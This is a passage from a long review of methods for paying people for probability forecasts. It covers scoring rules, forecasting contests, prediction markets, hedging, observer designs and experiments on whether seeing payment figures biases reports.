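| Report, for a belief of 70% | Chance of the prize, binarized rule | Chance of the prize, probability matching |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 72.5% |
| 60% | 78% | 74% |
| 70% | 79% | 74.5% |
| 80% | 78% | 74% |
| 100% | 70% | 70% |

With a $10 prize, a ten-point misreport costs the observer ten cents under the binarized rule and five cents under probability matching. For the same misreport to cost a dollar, the prize would have to be $100 under the binarized rule and $200 under probability matching. Healy suggests that anyone comparing the methods should first equalise the incentives, for instance by using the binarized rule only half the time and otherwise giving the observer a lottery ticket whose chance of winning doesn't depend on her report.

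Other motives can easily outweigh such small losses. An observer who enjoys making bold predictions might gladly pay ten cents to say 80 instead of 70. Rounding to the nearest ten costs even less, because it moves an answer by at most five points, and under the binarized rule that loses no more than a quarter of 1 percent of the prize. Payment therefore gives people little reason to abandon the round numbers that Manski and others found in surveys.

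The payment rules also give observers little reason to study the game. Suppose an observer who pays no attention says 50 percent, while one who watches carefully learns that the chance of Left is either 30 or 70 percent, with each equally likely. Under the binarized rule, watching raises her chance of winning from 75 to 79 percent. With a $10 prize, that increase is worth 40 cents, while under probability matching the gain from watching is worth 20 cents. If watching carefully is more trouble to her than that, she does better to say 50 percent, which is still an honest report of what she knows.

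*Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2021) studies this problem with a coin of unknown bias. A forecaster will be paid for predicting one flip tomorrow and can practise today at a fixed cost per flip. She starts by treating every bias as equally likely. After *n* practice flips with *k* heads, she should estimate the chance of heads as (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so if her first flip lands heads, her estimate rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

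Under the quadratic rule with a top payment of $1, the first practice flip raises her expected payment by 2.8 cents, the next by 1.4, and later ones by less. If each flip costs her two cents, she will flip once and stop. Every proper rule would lead her to report honestly what she had learned, but Neyman and colleagues show that rules with the same average cost can encourage different amounts of practice, and they derive the one that minimises her error when flips are cheap. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2020) also chooses among proper rules by how much more a forecaster earns by making an effort to learn.

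Schlag and colleagues prove that if a proper rule has the same lowest and highest payments as the quadratic rule but a different shape, its incentives must be weaker around at least some beliefs. A researcher who knows roughly what observers will believe can choose a rule with stronger incentives around those beliefs and weaker ones elsewhere. A researcher who doesn't know this and wants stronger incentives everywhere has to increase the payments.

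### Why a prize for the best forecaster fails

A contest that gives a large prize to the most accurate forecaster isn't proper, even if the organiser ranks people by a proper rule, because a forecaster who wants to win doesn't try to maximise her average score. Many forecasting tournaments still offer such a prize, which looks like an inexpensive way to strengthen incentives.

Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give an example in which one forecaster thinks an event has an 80 percent chance and another thinks it has a 90 percent chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen. If she exaggerates and says 95 percent, she wins if it does happen, so by her own estimate her chance of winning rises from 20 to 80 percent.

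Forecasters do think this way. Witkowski and colleagues describe the winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games, held on the data-science website Kaggle. He built one model of the games and another of his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

The temptation is weaker in a contest with many events, because a few bold forecasts are less likely to decide the result. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, examined an American football contest that covered about 260 games a season, used a quadratic rule, and gave cash prizes to the top three players. In their simulations, a player who started with good probabilities was most likely to win a prize if she shifted each by only one percentage point. Many players went much further. About 40 percent claimed certainty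 in at least a tenth of their games, and they made up only 5 percent of the players who finished in the top 5 percent.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly best for everyone if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner. Their solution is a lottery in which a better score brings a better chance of winning. With two forecasters, each one's chance could be 50 percent plus half the difference between her quadratic score and her rival's. In the example above, the forecaster who believes 80 percent would estimate her chance of winning at 50.5 percent if she reported 80 percent and 49.4 percent if she reported 95 percent.

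Honest reporting again gives a forecaster the best chance of winning, but only by about one percentage point, and the worse forecaster wins the prize almost as often as the better one. Witkowski and colleagues address this second problem by running a separate lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent events grows, the best forecaster's chance of winning approaches 100 percent.

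### Prediction markets

In a *prediction market*, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Traders who are right make money, so these markets also pay for accuracy, but they produce a price instead of a probability from each person. The Iowa Electronic Markets have offered such contracts on American elections since 1988, and researchers have commonly read a price of 60 cents as a 60 percent chance.

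Manski (2004) asks in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* what can be inferred from the price about traders' beliefs. He assumes that traders care only about average winnings, take the price as given, and have budgets unrelated to their beliefs. Traders who think the event's chance is above the price then spend their whole budgets on contracts for it, and those who think it is below the price spend theirs on contracts against it.

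Suppose there are 100 traders with $1 each, and the price is 60 cents. A contract against the event costs 40 cents, and the market must issue equal numbers of both kinds. If 60 traders bet on the event, their $60 buys 100 contracts. The other 40 traders have $40, which also buys 100 contracts at 40 cents each, so the market balances. With any other split it would not. In general, if a share *F* of traders have beliefs above the price *π*, the market balances when

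*F*/*π* = (1 − *F*)/(1 − *π*), which means *F* = *π*

A price of 60 cents therefore shows that 60 percent of traders put the chance above 60 percent. It doesn't show how far each trader's estimate is from 60 percent, so the average belief could lie anywhere within a range.

- Lowest: 60 percent of traders believe barely more than 60 percent and the rest believe 0, so the average is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 percent.
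- Highest: 60 percent of traders are certain of the event and the rest believe barely less than 60 percent, so the average is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 84 percent.

For any price *π*, traders' average belief lies between *π*² and 2*π* − *π*². The range is widest at 50 cents, where it runs from 25 to 75 percent, and narrows as the price approaches zero or one dollar. Manski applies the formula to a contract on whether Saddam Hussein would lose power in Iraq by June 2003. Its price of 75 cents in October 2002 was compatible with an average belief of anywhere from about 56 to 94 percent. The result also holds if traders learn from the market and move their beliefs part of the way towards the price, because each stays on the same side of it and places the same bet.

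Wolfers and Zitzewitz reply that the wide range comes from the assumption that traders ignore risk. Manski's trader stakes her whole budget whether she thinks the chance is 61 or 99 percent, so the market registers which side she is on but not how strongly she feels. A risk-averse trader bets more when she disagrees more with the price. If the value of money to her rises with its logarithm, and she has wealth *y* and belief *q*, the number of contracts she buys is

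*y*(*q* − *π*)/[*π*(1 − *π*)]

A negative number means she bets against the event. Purchases for and against must cancel out. If wealth is unrelated to beliefs, the differences between *q* and *π* must therefore add up to zero, so the price equals the average belief. In Manski's lowest case, traders of this kind would push the price from 60 cents down to 36. If richer traders hold different beliefs, the price is still an average, but weighted toward their beliefs.

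With other degrees of risk aversion, the price no longer exactly matches the average belief. When Wolfers and Zitzewitz assumed that beliefs were spread evenly over a range of ten percentage points, the price was typically within a point of the average, though the gap was larger if traders ignored risk. On the eve of the 2004 presidential election, a contract on George W. Bush cost 55 cents, and polls showed that about 62 percent of people thought he was more likely to win than John Kerry. Under Wolfers and Zitzewitz's models, the average belief in a Bush victory was between 54 and 59 percent. They conclude that Manski's assumptions are the worst case for inferring beliefs from prices, though he had thought they might be a best case.

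Their reply is convincing for markets in which traders roughly agree. It is weaker when beliefs vary widely, as they did when Michigan survey respondents estimated the chance that shares would gain at least 10 percent in a year. The average answer was 31 percent, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, and the price Wolfers and Zitzewitz simulated from these answers depended considerably on how much risk aversion they assumed. Their largest set of individual beliefs came from the football contest, whose prizes gave players a reason to exaggerate. They excluded players who often claimed certainty, but could not know whether the others had reported honestly.

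Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) objects that supporters of these markets claim that prices predict events well, not that they equal the traders' average belief. That is a good defence of markets as forecasting tools, but it doesn't help a researcher who wants to know what people believe. A market also leaves out everyone who chooses not to trade. Manski therefore prefers to ask people directly, and adds that survey researchers worried about incentives could pay respondents by a proper scoring rule.

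### What properness guarantees

In the derivation of the quadratic rule, *p* is whatever the observer believes when she answers. She may have formed that belief by watching five rounds closely, by remembering a single striking move, or by taking a hint from the question's wording. The rule gives her the same reason to report that belief in each case.

Such a shift barely changes an observer's earnings. Suppose the player presses Left 55 percent of the time, and observers give the answers from the earlier example, 60 percent for Left and 50 percent for Right. Each answer is five points too high, so under the quadratic rule each observer loses on average 0.05², or a quarter of 1 percent of the top payment, compared with someone who reported the true rate. If the top payment is $10, the framing effect costs each observer 2.5 cents per forecast.

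## Why researchers pay observers instead of participants

A proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts from people who have no other stake in the event. The player's opponent in the Left/Right game has another stake, because he wins money when their choices differ. He might use his forecast to insure against losing, play differently because someone asked him for a forecast, or state a belief that justifies a move he has already chosen. An observer has no reason to do any of this, but may know less than the players.

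### Hedging

*Hedging* means shifting a paid forecast away from what one believes, to insure against a loss if the event goes the other way. Suppose the opponent has decided to press Right in round six, so he wins $1 if the player presses Left and nothing if she presses Right. He thinks there is a 70 percent chance that she will press Left, and the researcher pays him up to $1 for his forecast under the quadratic rule.

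If he reports 70 percent, he collects $1.91 in total if she presses Left but only 51 cents if she presses Right. If he reports 58 percent instead, he collects $1.82 or 66 cents. The lower report costs him 1.4 cents on average but pays him more when he loses the game. If the value he places on money rises with its square root, 58 percent is his best report. His best report falls further as the amount he can win in the game increases.

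| Prize in the game if she presses Left | His best report | Total if Left | Total if Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% | $0.88 | $0.58 |
| $1 | 58% | $1.82 | $0.66 |
| $10 | 40% | $10.64 | $0.84 |

With $10 at stake, he reports that Left is the less likely button, although he believes it is the more likely one and is counting on Left to win. The calculation assumes that he thinks only about his earnings in the experiment. If he also considered his savings, sums this small would hardly affect his report.

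Armantier and Treich (2010) prove in *Eliciting Beliefs* that, under every proper scoring rule, the more any risk-averse person gains from an event, the lower the chance she reports. This can make her report more accurate, because risk aversion alone pushes reports of unlikely events up towards 50 percent. For someone who gains 50 cents from an event and gives it a 25 percent chance, the two effects cancel exactly. An honest report leaves her with 94 cents whether or not the event happens, so she has nothing to insure against.

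Forecasts can become useless if the forecaster also chooses how much to bet on the event. Suppose she is paid for accuracy, reports 70 percent, and can bet at even odds. Lowering her report by one point costs her about 0.6 cents if the event happens and earns her about 1.4 cents if it doesn't. Betting one more cent earns her a cent if the event happens and costs her a cent if it doesn't. Doing both earns her about 0.4 cents either way. Whatever she believes, she should keep lowering her report until it reaches 50 percent or she has no more money to bet. Armantier and Treich show that people with a range of beliefs should report exactly 50 percent and express their confidence only through the size of the bet. A player in a game is in a similar position because her move is a kind of bet on what the other player will do.

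In 2009 Armantier and Treich tested these predictions on 301 current and former university students in Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso. The participants gave probabilities for 30 events that depended on a roll of two ten-sided dice, with true chances from 3 to 90 percent. The researchers then picked one event at random and paid up to 4,000 CFA francs, about $9, under the quadratic rule. One group received only this payment. If the event happened, a second group also received a bonus of 2,000 francs, and a third group received a bonus of 8,000.

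The bonus lowered the reported chances of most events whose true chance was above 25 percent, and the larger bonus lowered them further. Participants put an event on the wrong side of 50 percent about 1.9 times in 30 without a bonus and 3.7 times in 30 with the large one. But they hedged less than the theory predicts. For the simplest events, reports matched the true chance at about 48 percent without a bonus and 39 percent with the large one, whereas risk-averse people who calculated perfectly would have understated the chance of every event with the large bonus.

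Participants in two other groups could bet up to 2,000 francs on each event. They bet more on the more likely events, but reported lower probabilities for those events than people who could not bet. The effect was again weaker than predicted, and the probabilities they reported still rose with the true probability.

Armantier and Treich warn that risk aversion may have mattered more than usual because they paid more than most laboratories do. Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues, in *Belief elicitation in experiments*, conclude that hedging is not a major problem unless the opportunity is very prominent. When the opportunity is easy to see and worth taking, many people hedge, and some change their play because they expect others to hedge.

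Researchers can prevent hedging by paying for either the game or the forecast, chosen at random. Participants then never receive both payments, so they cannot use one to offset a loss on the other. But each task counts only half the time, which halves an already small expected penalty for misreporting. Researchers can also pair each participant with two people, one to play against and one whose choice the participant forecasts. Rewarding the forecast with chances to win a prize does not prevent hedging if the game still pays money.

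### When asking changes the play

Asking a player for a forecast can also make her think harder about the other side. In an experiment quoted in the Overcoming Bias post, Rutström and Wilcox (2008, *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs*) found that paid forecasts changed some players' moves. Pairs of students at the University of South Carolina played a lopsided version of the Left/Right game for 36 rounds. One player won $3.80 if she pressed Up and her partner pressed Left, but 20 cents if she pressed Down and he pressed Right. In the other two cases, he won 20 cents.

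Eighty of the students played without predicting their partner's choices. Another 92 began each round by guessing which button their partner would press, with no reward for being right. The last 92 estimated the probability, in tenths, that their partner would press a given button, and earned up to 10 cents a round under the quadratic scoring rule.

Only the players who could win $3.80 changed how they played, and only in the paid group. Rutström and Wilcox used a model of learning to estimate what the players with the large prize believed at the start. Those who made no forecasts played as if Left had an 89 percent chance, though only 40 percent of their partners pressed it in the first round. Those who made paid forecasts played as if the chance were 45 percent, and 35 percent of their partners pressed Left. The first estimate is imprecise, but the pattern fits the researchers' explanation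 that the large prize draws people to Up, while forecasting reminds them that the partner has a strong reason to avoid Left. Players who made no forecasts needed about twenty rounds to learn as much.

Hedging is an unlikely explanation, because a forecast worth at most 10 cents would do little to offset the loss of a $3.80 prize. The experiment cannot show whether the payment itself mattered, because the paid group also answered a more demanding question, which may have caused the change. They had to choose a number from a table of payoffs, while the unpaid group only named a button.

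Rutström and Wilcox list four other studies that found that asking players for forecasts affects how they play, and three that found no effect. They suspect that the effect appears when a player's first impulse conflicts with what she would do after thinking about the other person. One study that found an effect used a prisoner's dilemma, in which players are tempted both to cooperate and to cheat. Some studies may also have been too small to detect an effect.

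Paying players for forecasts can change their play more deliberately if the same two people meet repeatedly. Pęski and Stewart write that Nyarko and Schotter worried their players might coordinate on predictable moves to earn more from their forecasts. The two players' winnings in Nyarko and Schotter's game always added up to the same total, so a pair could take turns winning without reducing their combined winnings, and both would collect the full payment for every forecast.

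### Beliefs that justify a choice

Suppose the opponent presses Right on a hunch, and a researcher asks him how likely the player is to press Left. He might say eighty percent because forty percent would make his move look foolish. Palfrey and Wang list such rationalisation among the reasons to doubt players' forecasts. Rutström and Wilcox suggest that it need not involve vanity. People may feel drawn to a button without knowing why and, when asked what they expect, work backwards to a belief that would explain the inclination.

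The evidence for this is indirect. Nyarko and Schotter (2002), in *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs*, paid players to forecast the other player's move in every round. A working-paper version, *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Real Beliefs*, reports that players acted on their stated beliefs rather than on the beliefs that standard formulas would derive from past moves. This could happen because beliefs guided the moves, or because players chose their moves first and then stated beliefs to match. In Rutström and Wilcox's game, by contrast, a formula based on the partner's past moves predicted the moves of players with the large prize better than those players' stated beliefs did.

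### The observer design

The observer design avoids these problems by having one person make the choice and another forecast it. As in Palfrey and Wang's experiment, outsiders learn the game, watch the first rounds of recorded play, and forecast one player's next action. The researcher then reveals the action and pays the observers according to a proper scoring rule. The revealed action becomes part of the history for the next forecast.

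The observer's answers cannot influence moves that the players have already made. But a risk-averse observer may still report probabilities closer to 50 percent than he believes, because the forecast payment itself remains risky.

Using observers also lets many people forecast the same move after seeing the same history. In a live game, each player sees a different history and partly causes it. If two players disagree about what will happen next, the researcher cannot easily tell whether it is because they reason differently or because they saw different histories.

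### Observers compared with players

Palfrey and Wang could compare their observers' forecasts with those that Nyarko and Schotter's players had made about the same moves. In each round of the game, the two players divided eight points. One player received six points if both chose Green, five if both chose Red, and three if their choices differed. In theory, each should choose Green 40 percent of the time, in no predictable order.

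Palfrey and Wang paid a third of the observers by the quadratic rule, a third by the logarithmic rule and a third by the linear rule, which is not proper. All observers had to give forecasts between 10 and 90 percent because the logarithmic penalty is infinite at the extremes. The players had also earned money for their forecasts by a quadratic rule, but they could give any forecast from 0 to 100 percent.

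| Who forecast | Correlation of forecasts with actual moves | Rise in frequency of Green per point of forecast | Average distance of forecasts from 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observers, quadratic rule | 0.14 | 0.30 | 16 |
| Observers, logarithmic rule | 0.09 | 0.31 | 10 |
| Observers, linear rule | −0.09 | −0.17 | 19 |
| Players, quadratic rule | 0.02 | 0.03 | 24 |

The third column shows how much the frequency of Green rose with each extra point of forecast. It would be 1 for a perfectly calibrated forecaster, and it was about a third for observers under the two proper rules. Players' forecasts contained almost no information about what their opponents did. In an earlier draft, Palfrey and Wang wrote that this raised doubts about whether researchers can reliably elicit beliefs from people with a stake in the outcome.

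The comparison between observers and players is weaker than it looks. Palfrey and Wang found that the observers' figures under the proper rules were significantly above zero and the players' figure was not, but this does not show that observers differ from players. The players' figure and the quadratic observers' figure each have a standard error of 0.15. If the two estimates are independent, the gap between them is only about 1.3 times its own standard error, which could easily be due to chance. The observers also attended a different university from the players and read different instructions.

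Taking part does not seem to explain why the players' forecasts were more extreme. When Palfrey and Wang let additional observers use the whole scale under the quadratic rule, their forecasts were on average 23.8 points from 50, almost the same as the players' 24.0. Hedging would also be an odd explanation, because a player who expects Green chooses her move to profit from Green, so insuring against a loss would usually move her forecast towards 50.

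The payment rule made a clearer difference. Under the linear rule, which rewards exaggeration, a third of all forecasts were at the limits of 10 or 90 percent, compared with 20 percent under the quadratic rule and 2.5 percent under the logarithmic rule. The quadratic and logarithmic rules are both proper and should have produced similar forecasts, but forecasts under the quadratic rule were 60 percent further from 50. Since both groups watched the same players, the forecasts under at least one of these two rules did not simply reflect what observers believed.

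Palfrey and Wang also examined whether observers learn from each other. After each forecast, observers saw the forecasts of the three others in their group and could revise their own. They did so between a third and just over half of the time, depending on the rule. The revisions brought their forecasts closer together but hardly made them more accurate. Researchers who want independent judgements should therefore collect them before observers see one another's answers.

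### How much observers differ

Hyndman and colleagues recruited 91 observers at New York University to watch pairs of students play two games for 20 rounds each. Everyone in a session saw the same two sequences of moves. Before each round, the observers estimated the probability of each of three possible actions. A quadratic scoring rule determined how much they earned for their forecasts.

The researchers scored accuracy from 0 to 1. Someone who always gave the three actions equal chances would score 0.667 without watching at all.

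| What the players did | Average score | Worst observer | Best observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled on the same moves from round 6 | 0.820 | 0.415 | 0.925 |
| Settled on the same moves from round 17 | 0.656 | 0.431 | 0.807 |
| Never settled (first game) | 0.644 | 0.458 | 0.742 |
| Never settled (second game) | 0.642 | 0.424 | 0.736 |

Only the first sequence was easy to predict, because the player repeated the same action for most of the session. In the other three, the average observer did slightly worse than someone who paid no attention. Observers were too confident. Even among those who watched only games that never settled, 63 percent gave some action a 100 percent chance at least once.

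Observers who ranked high in one game tended to rank high in the other, so luck does not explain all of the variation. This pattern was clear for the games that settled and less clear for the rest. The best and worst observers began with similar beliefs, but the best reacted faster to new moves. The best observers also assumed that the player would often fail to choose the most profitable action, whereas the worst thought he was more skilled.

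When Hyndman and colleagues fitted a model of belief formation to everyone's forecasts together, its predictions were much more accurate than the average observer's. A researcher who wants to predict a player's move should therefore recruit many observers and combine their answers, because relying on one randomly chosen observer may be worse than using none. Low accuracy matters less to a researcher who only wants to know what people expect.

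### What observers cannot report

An observer of the Left/Right game sees nearly everything on the players' screens, but an observer outside the laboratory may miss a great deal. Armantier and Treich note that firms increasingly ask their employees to predict sales and completion dates. An engineer on a late project knows which parts don't work yet, while an outsider knows only the official schedule. But the engineer also has a job to protect, so the person with the best information may have the strongest reason to distort it. Armantier and Treich add that someone with no stake in an event has had little reason to learn about it beforehand.

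Observers may also project their own choices onto others, so someone who would press Left may overestimate the chance that a stranger will. Palfrey and Wang's observers played the game before forecasting, which may have encouraged this mistake. Projection alone does not explain Hyndman and colleagues' results, however. Their worst observers acted less consistently on their own beliefs than the best ones did, yet they expected more consistent behaviour from the player.

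The most basic limitation is that observers report their own beliefs, which may differ from those of the person making the decision. Palfrey and Wang compared each observer group's average forecast with the player's forecast of the same move and found a correlation of 0.17 under the quadratic rule and about zero under the logarithmic one. Observers are therefore a poor substitute for participants when a researcher wants to explain a choice. In Manski's ultimatum game, for example, only the proposer's own belief about the responder can help reveal her motives, however accurate an observer's belief may be.

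### Paying participants without distorting their choices

A researcher who needs participants' own beliefs can look for questions that don't affect their choices. Pęski and Stewart identify these questions. They assume that the researcher randomly pays for either the choice or the forecast, which makes hedging impossible. But a participant might still make a bad choice on purpose because its result is easier to predict.

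Suppose a student answers a multiple-choice question and then states the chance that she got it right. A coin toss decides whether the researcher pays her $5 for a correct answer or pays for her forecast under the binarized rule, with a $10 prize. Her best guess has a 40 percent chance of being right, and she knows that another option is wrong. If she gives her best guess and reports 40 percent, she has a 76 percent chance of winning the prize if the toss selects the forecast, and she expects to earn $4.80. If she picks the option she knows is wrong and reports 0 percent, she is sure to win the prize if the toss selects the forecast, and she expects to earn $5.00.

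Probability matching gives a forecaster a reason to report honestly, and it also removes the temptation to answer wrongly on purpose. If she reports honestly, her chance of winning the prize rises with her confidence in her answer. She has a 58 percent chance if she gives her best guess, but only 50 percent if she gives an answer she knows is wrong.

This works because the researcher asks about exactly what the student is trying to maximise, but it can fail on a longer test. In an example from Pęski and Stewart, a test contains the same four-option question four times, and the researcher asks for the chance of scoring at least one point. A student who gives a different answer each time is certain to score exactly one point, so she can report 100 percent and earn the most from her forecast. If her best guess has a 40 percent chance of being right, giving it all four times would instead score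 1.6 points on average. Pęski and Stewart prove that no payment scheme can make honesty the best strategy for this kind of question without distorting some people's answers.

The recommended alternative is to ask about payoffs. A researcher can always ask how much a participant expects to earn from her choice, or how much she would pay to replace it with whatever turns out to be best. The second question measures expected regret and can replace a question about confidence. Researchers can also safely pay a participant to forecast anything that her own choice doesn't affect. In a single round of the Left/Right game, the two players press their buttons at the same time, so researchers can safely pay each player to forecast the other's move.

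Passing this test guarantees only that the payments do not reward a different choice. Players may still change their minds because the question made them think, as Rutström and Wilcox's players seem to have done, or report a belief that justifies a choice they have already made.

### Predicting a protest in Hong Kong

In some field studies, only participants can supply the beliefs that researchers need. In *Protests as Strategic Games*, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2017) studied whether people are more or less likely to join a protest when they expect others to join. A week before Hong Kong's annual pro-democracy march on July 1, 2016, they surveyed students at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. The students said whether they planned to march and guessed what percentage of the other students surveyed planned to. A guess within two percentage points of the truth earned 10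 Hong Kong dollars, a little over one US dollar.

The average guess was 15.8 percent, and 16.9 percent of the students were planning to march. Individual guesses varied widely, with a standard deviation of 15.8 points. The students were participants in the event they were forecasting. But more than 1,700 surveys were completed, so one student's plan changed the percentage by less than a tenth of a point, and no student could win the bonus by changing her own plans.

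The day before the march, the researchers told a random two-thirds of the students that 17 percent planned to go. Students who had guessed too low then expected a larger turnout but were less likely to march. Those who had guessed too high expected a smaller turnout and were more likely to march. Cantoni and colleagues conclude that students left the protest to others when they thought enough others would go. Rationalisation cannot easily explain this result, because the researchers chose at random who received the information.

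The students predicted participants' behaviour much less accurately than their plans. They also earned a bonus for guessing how many participants would actually march, and on the eve of the protest their average guess was 14.5 percent. Only 3 percent later said they had gone. The researchers suggest that turnout fell because a bookseller whom the authorities had detained announced that morning that he would not lead the march, out of fear for his safety. The error is therefore weak evidence about the students' judgement in general, since one piece of news could have made all their forecasts wrong.

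Canen and Chakraborty (2022), in *Choosing the Best Incentives for Belief Elicitation*, question which belief the bonus rewarded. A student who wins only if she comes within two points should report the turnout she considers most likely, which may differ from the turnout she expects on average. For example, she might think 14 percent is most likely but see some chance of a huge march, which raises her average to 27 percent. When she learns that 17 percent plan to go, both figures move to about 17, so the guess she reports rises while her average falls. If she then stays at home, it looks to the researchers as if expecting more protesters made her less interested in going. But she may have stayed at home because she expected fewer on average and wanted the safety of a crowd, which would support the opposite conclusion.

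Canen and Chakraborty fitted a family of such lopsided beliefs to the students' answers. In their simulation, the most likely value and the average moved in opposite directions for 35 percent of the beliefs. That figure depends on the shapes they assumed, and they do not claim that the original conclusion is wrong. If students' beliefs were symmetric around a single peak, the most likely value would equal the average and the conclusion would stand. Paying the students according to the squared error of their guesses would have made this assumption unnecessary, because under that rule the best guess is the average.

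## Whether paid reports are more accurate than unpaid ones

Economists call a chance that the experimenter sets and discloses an *induced probability*. For example, a researcher tells a participant that there is a 30 percent chance of picking the red urn, then asks her for that chance. This is the cleanest test of a payment rule because the participant has nothing to work out, and the right answer is 30 percent. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) used this test on the binarized scoring rule, which pays in chances of winning a fixed prize. Participants who saw exactly how their answers affected those chances gave more wrong answers than participants who did not.

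### Reporting a chance that everyone knows

Danz and colleagues recruited undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh, about 60 for each version of the experiment. In each of ten rounds, the students learned the chance that the red urn would be picked, which was 20, 30, 50, 70 or 80 percent, and reported it back. They then saw two balls drawn from the chosen urn and gave a new estimate after each. A few of the answers, chosen at random, gave them a chance to win $8. The researchers told everyone that the most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning.

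The groups differed in what else they knew about the rule. One group saw the chances of winning for every possible answer, and a second also had a calculator that combined those chances into a single figure. A third read only a short description of the procedure, which in Wilson and Vespa's version uses two random numbers. The last group knew only that accuracy paid best.

| What participants knew about the rule | Wrong answers when the chance was 50% | Wrong answers at other chances | Wrong answers at other chances that moved towards 50% |
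|---|---|---|---|
| All the figures | 25% | 53% | 28% |
| All the figures, plus a calculator | 22% | 40% | 17% |
| A description without figures | 20% | 28% | 11% |
| Only that accuracy pays best | 24% | 20% | 6% |

Across all the probabilities, students who had the full payment figures gave the wrong answer 41.5 percent of the time. Only 15 percent of them reported the right number in all ten rounds, compared with 50 percent of those who knew only that accuracy paid best. Few of the errors were accidental, since the average wrong answer was 17 points off.

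A cautious answer can look attractive even though it lowers the overall chance of winning. Suppose the chance of red is 80 percent. A student who says 80 has a 96 percent chance of winning if the urn is red and a 36 percent chance if it is blue. If she says 70 instead, her chance falls by 5 points if the urn is red and rises by 15 if it is blue. Because red is four times as likely as blue, the loss takes 4 points off her overall chance and the gain adds only 3, so it falls from 84 to 83 percent. One participant explained staying at 50 percent by saying that it gave a 75 percent chance of the $8 whatever happened.

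In theory, dislike of risk should not matter under this rule, and the students' measured attitudes to risk did not predict their errors. Danz and colleagues roughly divide the wrong answers at chances other than 50 percent by cause. They attribute 38 percent to the task itself, because that share would have occurred without any figures. Another 25 percent disappeared when students had the calculator, which suggests they had trouble combining the two chances. The remaining 37 percent must come from something else about the incentives, such as wanting a decent chance of winning whichever urn came up.

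In another group, students began without figures but learned after each round what chance of winning their answers had given them. Their error rate rose from 22 percent in the first two rounds to 34 percent in the last two. This supports the claim that the figures cause errors, but it is poor evidence that they pull answers towards the centre. In those last two rounds, when the chance was not 50 percent, 28 percent of answers were wrong in the direction of the nearer extreme and only 9 percent in the direction of 50. This is the opposite of the main result, though the numbers are small.

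Danz and colleagues also tested the incentives without asking about beliefs. They offered 162 people a choice among eleven pairs of lottery tickets, each with one red and one blue ticket, with the same chances of winning as under the binarized rule. When the red ticket had a 20 percent chance of being the one that counted, half the participants chose a pair that matched an answer closer to 50 percent, and a fifth chose one that matched an answer closer to zero. That leaves at most 30 percent who chose the pair with the best overall chance of winning. Nobody had told these participants which choice was best, so the result shows how people respond to the incentives when they have to judge them for themselves.

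Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the original data and confirmed the bias towards the centre. That makes a mistake in the analysis unlikely, but it doesn't test whether new participants would behave the same way. Danz and colleagues' online test of the ordinary quadratic rule, which pays in money, gives some further support. Among its 120 participants, when the chance was not 50 percent, those who saw the figures were wrong 39 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for those who did not.

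### What the bias does to a study

Such errors can change a study's conclusions if some groups hold more extreme beliefs than others. Danz and colleagues repeated a 2007 experiment in which Niederle and Vesterlund found that men entered competitions more readily than women, partly because men were more confident of winning. In the new version, 142 students from the University of California, Santa Barbara, added numbers and estimated their chance of coming first in a group of four.

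Among students who did not see the figures for the binarized rule, men put their chance of winning 15 percentage points higher than women who had performed equally well. Among those who saw the figures, the gap was 4 points and could easily have been due to chance. A researcher with only the second set of answers would conclude that confidence does not help explain why men compete more.

The two gaps differ by 11 points, only about 1.4 standard errors, so this experiment alone does not establish that the figures reduced the gap. The urn results make the explanation plausible. Men's estimates were further from the centre to begin with, so a pull towards the centre would affect them more.

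These experiments provide little evidence on whether researchers should pay for forecasts at all, because Danz and colleagues paid every group. The students who knew only that accuracy paid best could win the same $8 as the others. Repeating a known number also takes no thought, so the task doesn't test whether payment makes people think, which is one of the main reasons for paying.

Students did have to think about their later guesses, which they made after seeing balls drawn from the urn. Among students given full figures, 33 percent of these guesses were more than 15 percentage points from the correct answer, compared with 25 to 28 percent in most of the other groups. When the correct answer was well away from 50 percent, students with full figures still said exactly 50 about 12 percent of the time, four times as often as students without them. The figures therefore made guesses less accurate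 on the harder task too, though the effect was smaller than on the easy one.

### Paid answers against unpaid ones

Danz and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which paid reports did better than unpaid ones, but the result depends on the standard used. Burdea and Woon (2021), in *Online Belief Elicitation Methods*, summarise the laboratory evidence as showing that paid reports are better at predicting participants' own later behaviour but no closer to the truth. One such study, *Belief elicitation*, compared unpaid reports with five paid methods in a simple two-player game and found no differences among the five paid methods. The closer match with behaviour does not prove that paid reports are more honest, because paid players may take more care to make their forecasts fit their moves.

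Burdea and Woon ran their own comparison online, where participants vary more in education than university students and may be watching television while they take part. In December 2019 they recruited 470 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. One group received a flat fee of 20 cents for each part. People in the other two groups could win 40 cents in each part, one group under the binarized rule and the other through probability matching, in which a person's report determines whether they get a bet on the event or a lottery ticket. The first part covered physical events with known chances, such as rolls of a die.

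| | Flat fee | Probability matching | Binarized rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers exactly equal to the known chance | 60% | 54% | 62% |
| Average error, in percentage points | 11.3 | 12.8 | 11.3 |
| Questions about the payment answered correctly at the first attempt | 72% | 47% | 73% |
| Difficulty of the payment instructions, rated from 1 to 5 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| Average time for the whole study | 12 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |

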